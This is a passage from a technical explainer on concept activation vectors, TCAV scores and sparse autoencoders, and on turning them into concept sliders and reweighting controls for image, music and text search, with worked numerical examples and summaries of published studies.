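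In simulated data where a tag had three senses, one shared CAV put 61.5% of film pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate CAVs reached 92.2%. When the researchers merged the real tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, "funny", allowing several senses raised accuracy from 70.5% to 87.4%. It also raised accuracy from 50.5% to 59.3% on a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should have no direction. Some of the gain for "funny" therefore probably comes from the extra flexibility of having several CAVs.

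SMILY gives every user the same directions, based on two pathologists' labels. Sharing directions should do little harm if other pathologists disagree only about how much fusion counts as fused, because they can move the slider further. But if they mean different things by "silky", a shared direction may suit none of them.

### Choosing a layer and fitting the classifier

A search slider leaves little choice of layer because the CAV has to be in the same space as the embeddings being compared. For other controls, the best layer depends on the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted a classifier at many layers and kept the layers where it labelled at least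 90% of held-out examples correctly. Accuracy tended to rise in later layers, although colours were easy to classify in all layers.

The classifier computes w · h + b for an activation h, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The boundary is the set of points where w · h + b = 0. If h₁ and h₂ are both on the boundary, then w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0, so w is perpendicular to it. Dividing w by its length gives a CAV of length 1.

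The scale of the activations can distort the CAV. If one number in the activation becomes a thousand times larger, logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, gives it a weight a thousand times smaller. The CAV then has only a small component along that number, even though the concept changes it most. Rescaling all the numbers to a common range reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that people who fit CAVs often neglect this step.

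### Separating a concept and adding it

Even with good examples and sensible scaling, the classifier's direction may be the wrong one for a slider. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. The concept adds (1, 0), and something unrelated, such as staining, adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). The first number alone separates the images poorly, because a heavily stained image without the concept can score higher than a pale image with it. But the first number minus the second is always 1 with the concept and 0 without it, regardless of staining. The best classifier therefore has weights (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the concept.

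This direction works well for detecting the concept but poorly for adding it, because moving along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept never changes. Adding (1, −1) amounts to adding two units of the concept and removing one unit of staining. A slider built on this direction would return paler tissue with more of the concept, and users might conclude that the concept and pale staining go together.

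The simplest alternative is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives. If staining is equally heavy in both groups on average, it cancels out and the difference is exactly (1, 0).

A general formula relates the two directions. When both groups vary in the same way around their averages μ₊ and μ₋, the best linear classifier points along

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from anything that varies a lot. Noise with no preferred direction makes the tilt smaller. A formula that Pahde and colleagues derive gives the size of the effect in the staining example. If staining has a variance of 1 along its own direction and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.5, the classifier points along (1, −0.5). That is about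 27 degrees off instead of 45.

Pahde and colleagues also tested the two methods on images where they could measure the true direction. They stamped times onto some images of skin cancer, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated pictures of artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part. They found the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the difference in averages was closer to the true direction than a standard classifier's CAV, but the classifier was better at telling which images contained the concept.

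The gap mattered when they tried to stop networks from using the timestamp to recognise skin cancer. They retrained each network with a penalty for sensitivity along the learned direction, then measured how much of the evidence for its predictions came from the stamped area. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference in averages, but only to 54–60% with various classifiers. In the other two networks, neither method reduced the share by more than about 3 percentage points. In ResNet18, one of these two, the difference in averages raised accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp but lowered it on clean images from 84% to 76%.

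The difference in averages also has a weakness because it depends on balanced examples. If the positives in the staining example were half a unit more heavily stained on average, the difference would be (1.5, 0.5), and the slider would add staining. The classifier's direction would still be (1, −1). A builder who uses averages should therefore look for other features that accompany the concept in the examples and choose negatives that share them.

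For a slider, the difference in averages is usually the better starting point. It is quick to compute and has no settings to tune. The FastCAV method subtracts the average of all the examples instead, which gives the same direction but a different length. Pahde and colleagues still recommend considering a classifier for a tool that has to decide whether a concept is present.

### The TCAV score

Held-out accuracy shows whether a concept can be read from a layer, but a builder may also want to know whether moving along the CAV changes the network's output. Kim and colleagues designed a test for image classifiers called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. For an input x with activation h, it starts from the sensitivity of the score f for a class, such as zebra:

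S(x) = ∇f(h) · v

The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the zebra score changes as each number in the activation increases. Its dot product with v, written S, is the score's rate of change along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. If a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. A TCAV score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence, and one near 0 that it tends to lower the class score.

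Random pictures also produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random negatives, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues used 30 CAVs per concept and compared their scores with those of CAVs fitted to two sets of random images, so their test doesn't assume that random directions score exactly 0.5. Both tests can rule out a direction that behaves like a random one, but neither can show that a direction represents the labelled concept.

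A tilted CAV can make the TCAV score misleading. In the staining example, suppose that a class score depends only on the second number in the activation, so that the gradient is (0, 1). The concept doesn't change that number, so it has no influence on the class. But the sensitivity along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), is −1 for every input. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that the concept always lowers the class score.

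The true direction causes a different problem. Sensitivity along it is exactly zero, so a tiny error in the estimate determines the score. A CAV of (1, 0.001) gives a score of 1, and a CAV of (1, −0.001) gives a score of 0. More examples make the error smaller, but its sign still determines the score. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that for this reason TCAV scores can remain unstable even as the CAV stabilizes.

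Averaging over many runs helps, but it requires fitting many CAVs. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the all-or-nothing count with a gradual one. An input with sensitivity S contributes Φ(kS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k sets its steepness. With k = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0, while a sensitivity of 0.5 contributes almost exactly 1. Schnoor and colleagues calculate that, with a suitable steepness, a single CAV fitted to all the examples gives the same average score as several CAVs fitted to separate portions, with no more variance. This is a good reason not to divide up a small set of examples, although the calculation assumes normally distributed data.

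### Disagreement between layers

CAVs for the same concept in different layers can give contradictory scores. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, a set of artificial images containing coloured, textured shapes. Classifiers identified the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for crosses indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In ResNet-50, a network trained on photographs, classifiers identified stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. The scores in a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while those in earlier layers suggested no effect.

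A CAV added in one layer may have no exact equivalent in the next, partly because networks apply non-linear functions between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a CAV adds 1 to a number that was 2, the next layer receives 3 instead of 2. If the number was −3, the next layer receives 0 with or without the CAV. No single vector added in the next layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch in ResNet-50 and found that it remained even with a vector optimised to minimise it. Ordinary CAVs in adjacent layers still matched better than random directions.

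They recommend fitting CAVs in several layers and comparing the results. Two newer methods try to make this easier. *GCAV* (2025) combines a concept's CAVs into one global vector. In the GoogleNet network, the original scores for "cobwebbed" were high in some layers and almost zero in others, and the global vector made them much more consistent across layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) measures how far two layers agree by taking 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores and averaging over all the concepts. If a concept scores 0.9 in one layer and 0.6 in another, its agreement is 0.7. The paper proposes using the second-to-last layer in place of the others.

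Agreement between layers isn't evidence that the scores are right. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different parts of a concept, in which case smoothing the scores across layers would hide a real difference. They also avoid any layer with no non-linear function after it, because the gradient there is the same for every input, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

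### Concepts that travel together

Nicolson and colleagues also used Elements to control which concepts appeared together. They trained one network on images where colour and shape were independent, another on images where only triangles could be red, and a third on images where all triangles, and nothing else, were red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

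Even the small overlap between the two CAVs was enough to make TCAV scores misleading. In the second network, it gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on colour.

Concepts that exclude each other tend to have opposing CAVs. The direction for "red" also pointed away from "blue" and "green", so a slider for red would reduce both. This is reasonable for a single shape, which can have only one colour, but less useful in a search for images that contain both red and blue shapes. A builder can detect such links by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs before turning them into sliders.

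### Position in the image

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the examples. Many layers in image networks keep a separate list of numbers for each part of the image, so the classifier can weight each part differently. Nicolson and colleagues fitted some CAVs to images with stripes only on the left and others to images with stripes only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-stripe CAVs had high TCAV scores, while the right-stripe CAVs often scored no differently from random CAVs.

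A builder can check whether a CAV depends on position by measuring the length of its portion for each part of the image and drawing the lengths as a map. An even map suggests that position doesn't matter. The average map was even when the examples had stripes anywhere in the image, but when the stripes were all on one side, the map was close to zero on the other. Some concepts should depend on position, such as the dark corners in certain skin photographs, but a concept like a ruler shouldn't. If the ruler's map is bright in one corner, the builder probably needs pictures with rulers in more varied positions.

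### Misleading changes to the examples

Since a CAV depends on a few dozen examples, someone who tampers with them can change what it means. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge altered each concept picture so that its activation moved towards the average for unrelated pictures, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. After they did this to pictures of scaly textures, scaliness appeared much less important for recognising snakes, though the effect varied with the layer and the kind of snake.

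They could also give one concept the apparent importance of another. When they altered pictures of corgis so that the network's activations resembled those for honeycomb textures, TCAV indicated that corgis were important for recognising honeycombs, even though the network had not changed. An attacker doesn't always need access to the network under study. Pictures of stripes altered for one network also hid the importance of stripes for recognising zebras in two others with different designs.

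Brown and Kvinge tested the attack on explanations of networks, but it works by shifting the CAV, so it would also shift a slider built from the same pictures. Sabotage is unlikely at a hospital that labels its own slides, but more plausible when people download example sets or let users contribute to them. Random noise in the concept pictures also changed the scores, which is more worrying for everyday use because scanners and cameras differ. A builder can test for this by adding mild noise to the examples, refitting the CAV and checking how much its direction changes. Wenkmann and Garreau mention an earlier method, Adversarial CAV, that adds small disturbances to the concept examples during fitting and produces more stable vectors.

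## Finding concepts without labelled examples

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on a large set of embeddings, which search systems already store, and needs no labelled examples. Training takes fairly little compute, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what each of the SAE's directions means.

### Training an SAE

An SAE's encoder multiplies an embedding h by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score for every feature in the dictionary. A sparsity rule sets all but a few scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results to make ĥ, a reconstruction of the embedding. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction error as small as possible, on average, over many embeddings:

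loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The simplest sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the k highest scores. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, k is 2, and the dictionary has four directions: d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (0, 0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and d₄ = (0, −0.8, 0.6). The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the embedding. For h = (3.4, 3.7, 2), the scores are 5, 2, 0.5 and −1.76. TopK keeps the first two, and the decoder computes:

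5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2)

The reconstruction misses h by (0.4, −0.3, 0), so the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If d₁ represents guitar and d₂ represents singing, a slider that lowers guitar from 5 to 1 changes the reconstruction to (0.6, 0.8, 2) without changing the singing component. Without the sparsity rule, the SAE could reconstruct every embedding perfectly using meaningless directions.

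TopK gives every embedding the same number of features, although a solo piano piece presumably needs fewer than an orchestral one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) proposed ranking the scores across a whole batch of n embeddings and keeping the n × k highest. If the example above shared a batch with an embedding whose scores were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, BatchTopK would keep 5, 2 and 0.5 from the first embedding and only 0.4 from the second. In tests on a language model, some activations used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. As Barez and colleagues explain, this stops an input's features from depending on what else is in the batch.

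Increasing k can preserve more search quality but make the features less distinct. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on the embeddings of 8.8 million text passages, then searched with the reconstructions instead of the originals. On one standard measure of ranking quality, the search kept 80% of its original score with k = 32 and 90% with k = 128. To test how distinct the features were, they showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't activate it. The model identified the odd one out 86% of the time with k = 32 and 76% with k = 128.

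A slider can avoid most of the quality loss from SAE reconstruction by adding only the decoded change to the original embedding. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability* with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classified 57% of one image set correctly. Versions that used the SAE's reconstruction scored 39% or less, while adding a decoded change to the original embedding raised accuracy to 58%. The decoder adds up feature directions, so raising a feature by α moves the embedding by α along that feature's direction, as a CAV slider would.

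### Naming a feature

Park and colleagues had a language model name each feature by summarising what its most strongly activating passages had in common. To test the names, they showed people the names of a passage's features and asked them to pick out that passage from a set of ten. People chose correctly 94% of the time. However, the other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic would usually have been enough.

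This method assumes that the strongest examples are typical. A feature whose top images all show lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, might also respond weakly to any small dark dots. The top examples also can't show the inputs on which the feature should be active but isn't.

A second method compares the feature's direction with the embeddings of words, which is possible when a network puts text and images in the same space. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, named each feature after the word with the highest cosine similarity. One feature matched "smile" with a similarity of 0.59, and its top images and captions featured smiles. When they increased the strength of a feature named "germany" for a picture of an Irish police car, the second-closest result changed from a British police car to a German one.

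Text matching assumes that the vocabulary contains the right word and that the word and image embeddings for a concept point in the same direction. It also gives every feature a best match, however poor. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accepted a name only if its similarity to the feature was above 0.42 and more than twice that of the next-best word, and they allowed each feature only one name. In the SAE they used for their demonstrations, 140 of 6,144 features passed, or about 2%. The test is probably too strict, because the vocabulary includes near-duplicates such as "blue" and "bleu", and a good feature for blue could fail by matching both. Still, a builder can expect to find simple names for only a small share of an SAE's features.

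### Finding the features for a phrase

The opposite problem is finding which features to change when the phrase is already known, as when a music listener asks for "similar songs without the guitar". In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) used two networks, CLAP and MuQ, that embed recordings and text in a shared space. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 features on 512-dimensional embeddings of ten-second clips.

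The obvious method is to choose the feature that best matches the phrase's embedding, though one phrase often matches several features. When Guinot and colleagues tried about 300 tags for genres, moods, instruments and so on, they rarely found just one feature whose similarity to a given tag was more than four standard deviations above average.

The feature that best matches a phrase can also be the wrong one. Training brings a recording and its description together, but text and recordings still occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first rising with the amount of guitar and the second mainly separating text from recordings. The phrase "guitar" is at (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.6 with the feature direction (1, 0), which guitar recordings activate, and 0.8 with the feature direction (0, 1), which they hardly activate. Text matching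 therefore picks (0, 1), and the slider moves the query towards text instead of guitar music.

Guinot and colleagues' solution, called sparse inversion, looks for a small bundle of features that together reconstruct the phrase while still resembling a recording. It takes a list of feature scores u, applies the SAE's sparsity rule Π, decodes the result with the decoder D, and adjusts u to minimise:

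1 − cos(z, D(Π(u))) + γ Γ(D(Π(u)))

Here z is the phrase's embedding, so the first term is zero when the decoded bundle points in the same direction as z. The second term, Γ, measures how unusual the decoded embedding would be for a recording. It is the Mahalanobis distance from a sample of 10,000 real audio embeddings, which penalises deviations more in directions where recordings vary little. In the guitar example, recordings hardly vary in the second number, so Γ penalises the feature (0, 1) even though it improves the match with the text. The constant γ sets the balance between the two terms, and the study used 0.0001.

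The method needs no labelled clips or further training. It takes about 20 milliseconds per phrase on an ordinary processor, fast enough for a live search. Checking candidates with the whole audio network would take about 20 seconds. A final step reduces the weight of features that are active in many recordings, because these tend to be generic.

To check whether the chosen features track the concept in real music, Guinot and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect each of 20 common tags from those features alone. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a clip with the tag gets a higher score than a clip without it. The features chosen by text matching gave about 50%, no better than guessing, so the closest text match can be almost useless as a guide to the audio. Sparse inversion raised this to about 65–80%, and clips with the tag activated its features more often.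 Detection was still only moderate, since a classifier at 70% gives the higher score to the clip without the tag in three pairs out of ten.

### Edit strength and preservation in music

The music slider changes the recording's features. If s lists their activity levels and b is the bundle scaled to length 1, then turning the concept up by α gives s + αb. Turning it down by α gives s − αb, with any negative values set to zero. The system decodes the result and searches for the nearest recordings.

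Guinot and colleagues measured an edit's strength partly by how many more of the 100 nearest clips had the requested tag. They measured preservation by how much the clips' other tags changed, and used a classifier to check that the edited embedding still resembled audio. They gave less weight to tags that usually accompany the concept, so a slider for electric guitar wasn't penalised much for returning more rock. This suits a listener who expects rock, but it hides entanglement that would annoy someone who wants electric guitar without rock.

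Stronger edits changed more of the other tags, regardless of how the features were chosen. For the same amount of unwanted change, sparse inversion added or removed more of the requested concept than text matching did. For example, when the researchers turned up "piano" for an ambient electronic track, inversion moved the query closer to piano and kept it closer to real audio than text matching did.

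These comparisons favour inversion, but the curves plot the 90th percentile of edits at each level of preservation, so they show what good settings can achieve. Some combinations of concept, bundle size and strength still worked badly. The study involved no listeners. It also didn't compare inversion with CAVs fitted to tagged clips, so it doesn't show how much a builder loses by working without labels.

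### When features don't match their labels

Music sliders need bundles of features partly because a concept can split across several. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for language-model features that represent a word's first letter. One SAE had a feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This is mostly a nuisance, because a builder who finds both features can connect them to one slider.

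Absorption is more serious because it is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", for which the SAE used a separate feature whose direction included some of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from that feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

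The sparsity rule causes absorption. Suppose the direction a stands for "starts with S" and b for everything else about "short". The SAE can represent the word with two active features, one for a and one for b, or with a single feature for a + b. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so the sparsity rule favors the single feature. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four invented concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the first absorbed the direction of the second. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

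A user who set "starts with S" to zero would therefore remove it from most words but leave it in "short". A slider for glands might have no effect on images of fused glands if a more specific feature had absorbed the general one. The user could not see this problem in the top examples, because all of them would fit the label.

A larger dictionary can also combine concepts that users would prefer to control separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of pictures with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two for each picture. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one for each picture. This is sparser, but no single feature lets users adjust blue separately from shape.

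Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in the language model GPT-2. They took a dictionary of 49,152 features and trained a second SAE on its directions, which rewrote each one as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany, so a slider for Einstein would probably also bring in some of the Germany direction. But the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the originals, so they describe the original features incompletely. Smaller dictionaries instead missed some features. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half its size, including a feature for "make sure". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

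Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features if they start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in one 131,000-feature SAE were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than an older type that penalises total feature activity.

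*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation. Features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features individually have little effect. The unstable features often cover the same few dimensions in each run but divide them up differently, much as you can describe a position on a map by north and east or by northeast and northwest. A builder can therefore train an SAE two or three times and keep the features that recur. This makes a slider more reproducible but doesn't correct a wrong label. The builder has to recheck the labels after retraining the SAE, even if the underlying network hasn't changed.

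### PICASSO: an SAE for tissue images

*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes PICASSO, which extracts concepts from the kind of images that SMILY searches. (This is not the Kim who introduced CAVs.) PICASSO applies a TopK SAE to embeddings from Virchow2, a large network for tissue images. The SAE has 40,960 features, of which 30 are active on each image. Kim and colleagues trained it on more than 120 million small images from 32 types of cancer, which took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. Its reconstructions captured more than 80% of the variation in the embeddings.

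Two pathologists named the features, first by looking for a common pattern in the images that activated each one most. For subtler features, the researchers increased the feature's value and used another network, Emb2Img, to generate an image from the altered embedding. Increasing a lymphocyte feature, for example, produced an image with more lymphocytes. The generated images can show side effects of changing a feature that don't appear in the images that activate it most. But Emb2Img was trained on real tissue, where concepts occur together, so it may add some of these side effects itself. The pathologists confirmed that the features were recognisable and clinically meaningful, though the paper's main text doesn't give the number they named or how often they agreed.

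The best test of control involved tissue folds, an artefact of slide preparation. Kim and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on images in which folds appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on images in which they appeared with tumours. It detected 99% of tumours in images like those it had trained on, but only 61% in the reversed test, because it had learned to treat folds as a sign of normal tissue. When the researchers set five features associated with folds to zero, without retraining the classifier, detection rose to 95%.

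This is good evidence that the edit removed the misleading signal and preserved much of the information about tumours. In a separate check on 100 images with folds, switching off two features removed the folds from the generated pictures in over 80% of cases. But the main result counts only the tumours that the classifier found, so it doesn't show whether the edit also made the classifier mistake more normal tissue for cancer.

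Kim and colleagues also strengthened lymphocyte features in tumour images from breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. They present this as a simulation of a treatment that gives patients more tumour-fighting lymphocytes. The result shows how the survival model responds to the edit, but it is very weak evidence about the treatment, because patients whose tumours already contain many lymphocytes may do better for other reasons. The model could have learned that association. The researchers say such simulations can't replace clinical trials.

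### Choosing between CAVs and SAE features

| | CAV from labelled examples | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Often dozens to hundreds of examples per concept | Many unlabelled embeddings, collected once |
| Main human work | Choosing and labelling examples | Finding and naming features |
| Adding a concept | Collect new examples | Search the dictionary, which may not contain it |
| Common failure | The direction includes other differences between the examples | The feature covers part of a concept, or several concepts |
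| Basic check | Fit the CAV on separate halves of the examples | Train again from a different random start |

An SAE is most useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. One training run can produce thousands of possible sliders, including some that no expert would have requested. The case for an SAE is much weaker when a builder already knows the concept and has labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE's first-letter features matched the accuracy of classifiers trained on labels. Their comparison tested detection, and a good detector isn't always a good direction for a slider, but a feature that misses many examples of its concept is a poor basis for either a detector or a slider.

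Chatzoudis and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the improvement comes from labels. Turning up all of an image's active SAE features improved CLIP's accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points on three sets of images. Using the correct labels of similar images to choose a direction increased the SAE method's gain to as much as 21 points. But a version that used the same labels without an SAE gained 20 points on that test and did better than the SAE version on another set. The features most important for reconstructing an embedding may not be the most useful for the task.

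PICASSO also needed labels. Kim and colleagues found the fold features using 2,000 images that people had marked as folded or clean, and the lymphocyte features using 100,000 images labelled by another network. They could have used the same 2,000 images to compute the difference between the folded and clean averages, then removed folds along that direction. They didn't report how this method compares with the SAE, so we don't know whether the SAE removed folds more cleanly.

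For most search tools, a sensible approach is to browse an SAE's dictionary for promising concepts, then label a few dozen examples of each one that users want. The examples will show whether the concept's SAE feature is active wherever the concept appears. If it often isn't, the builder can use the same examples to fit a CAV instead.

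## Changing similarity with concept weights

After finding a direction for a concept, a builder has to decide what the control should do with it. A pathologist might want results with less inflammation, results with none, or a search that ignores inflammation. These similar-sounding requests need different calculations, so a control built for one can give the wrong results for another.

### Shifting, clamping and reweighting

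A shift moves the query embedding q by a fixed amount along the concept's direction v, as SMILY's sliders do:

q′ = q + αv

A clamp sets the concept to a chosen level, regardless of its level before. With an SAE, the system replaces a feature's activity z with a new value c, often zero, and decodes the result. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, note that editing a feature and decoding is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's direction d:

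q′ = q + (c − z)d

A clamp is therefore a shift whose size depends on the query. A builder can also clamp along a CAV of length 1, using the dot product q · v in place of z.

Reweighting leaves the query alone and changes the formula for similarity. The system describes each item by how much of every concept it contains, multiplies each amount by a weight that the user sets, and compares the weighted lists:

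sim(a, b) = cos(w ⊙ a, w ⊙ b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. A weight of 1 leaves a concept unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it from the comparison.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for gland shape and one for inflammation. The query is (0.8, 0.6), image A is (0.6, 0.8) and image B is (1, 0), so A is inflamed and B isn't.

| Request | Operation | Similarity of A | Similarity of B |
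|---|---|---|---|
| Images like this one | None | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Less inflammation | Shift inflammation by −0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| No inflammation | Clamp inflammation to 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignore inflammation | Give inflammation a weight of 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting 0.6 turns the query into (0.8, 0), so the search now prefers B and pushes A down for being inflamed. With a weight of 0, inflammation no longer counts for or against either image. Both then match perfectly, because gland shape is the only thing left to compare. (Real embeddings have many other numbers, which would still separate A from B.)

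The shift and the clamp agree here only because the query contained 0.6 of inflammation. For a query of (0.96, 0.28), the same shift gives −0.32, which is past "none", while the clamp still gives 0. A shift suits requests relative to the query, such as "more fused than this", while a clamp suits requests for a fixed level.

Raising a concept's weight makes it more important for images to match the query on that concept, which is different from asking for more of the concept. With a weight of 2 on inflammation, A scores 0.97 and B only 0.55, because matching the query's inflammation now counts for more. If the query had no inflammation, the same weight would favour images without any. A slider labelled "Inflammation" could reasonably control either the importance of matching or the amount of inflammation, so its label should specify which.

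One pathologist whom Cai and colleagues consulted wanted the system to ignore the inflammation and "look at everything around it". Turning down an inflammation slider in SMILY would instead favour uninflamed tissue, and could rank a past case with exactly the right glands lower because it was inflamed.

### Ignoring a concept in an existing search

"None" and "ignore" differ in the length they use for the stored item. In both cases, the query's inflammation no longer contributes to the dot product, which for image A is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The "none" clamp then divides by A's full length, including its inflammation, while "ignore" divides by A's length without inflammation, which is 0.6.

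This makes "ignore" easy to add to a search that already uses CAVs. If the stored embeddings and v have length 1, the system can store each item's score on the concept, s = x · v, and compute

sim = (q′ · x) / (‖q′‖ √(1 − s²))

where q′ is the query with the concept clamped to zero. For A, this gives 0.48 / (0.8 × 0.6) = 1. A search that ranks items by plain dot product never divides by their lengths, so it gives the same ranking for both requests.

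A user may also want to search by one concept alone. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) splits an image's embedding into parts for different concepts and ranks other images by their similarity to just one part. In the example, keeping only the query's inflammation gives (0, 0.6), which scores 0.8 with A and 0 with B. The stored images stay whole, so having a lot of other content lowers an image's score. If the stored images were also reduced to inflammation, any image with a trace of it would score 1, because cosine similarity disregards length.

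*Concept Retrieval* (Nizan, Shrout and Tal, 2025) changes the stored embeddings instead. Its system finds groups of images that each share a different concept with the query image. For a picture of an astronaut, one group shows sunsets and another shows people with backpacks on a journey. After finding each group, the system subtracts the shared concept only from the embeddings of images that match it best, so that the next round finds something new. Subtracting the astronaut concept from every image would damage later groups that should include astronauts, such as cartoons of astronauts.

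### Reweighting clothes

Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues applied reweighting to photographs of clothes in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (2026). They trained an SAE with 100 features on embeddings from the image network DINOv3, then picked 59 relevant features by hand. Their similarity measure, CSIM, is the cosine similarity between two images' lists of feature activities.

They gave the features for stripes and solid colours a weight of 0 to make a striped garment and a plain one count as more similar, and kept only those features to make the two count as less similar. They did the same for four other contrasts, averaging over 20 random pairs per image for up to 200 images per concept.

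| Contrast | Unsteered | Ignoring the contrast | Using only the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and solids | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Florals and stripes | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

All the scores moved in the intended direction. The measure also worked on a collection of clothing photographs other than the one used to train the SAE, so a set of concepts may be reusable across collections.

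These increases are less impressive, however, because the way cosine similarity is calculated makes them likely. If one garment has a high value for stripes and the other has almost none, stripes add to the length of the first garment's vector but hardly at all to the dot product, so removing them raises the similarity. The increases are evidence that the researchers had found the right features, but they don't show that the new scores match anyone's judgement, and Roberts and colleagues leave a user study to future work. They also tested pairs of images rather than searches, so we don't know how much the ranking of search results would change.

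Ignoring necklines raised the similarity only from 0.63 to 0.64. Roberts and colleagues suggest that more distinctive attributes, such as patterns, dominate the comparison. A rough calculation supports this. If neither garment in a pair has the other's feature, the figures imply that stripes and solids account for about a quarter of each list's squared length, but necklines for only about 2%. To make necklines count as much as stripes, a shopper would need to give them a weight of about 4, which would also multiply any errors in the neckline features by 4.

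Some properties may barely affect the similarity score. In a separate test with 1,000 features, a photograph's similarity to the original was still 0.997 after conversion to greyscale and 0.956 after its colours were inverted. Someone shopping for a red dress would probably find few features here whose weights they could raise to favour red. Before offering a control for a property, a builder can measure how far the similarity drops when only that property changes.

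### Steering a text search

In text search, researchers can measure how much a concept control reduces accuracy by using questions with known answers. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) trained a TopK SAE on embeddings of 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a large collection for testing search systems. They trained it to reconstruct each embedding and to preserve how relevant the documents were to each query.

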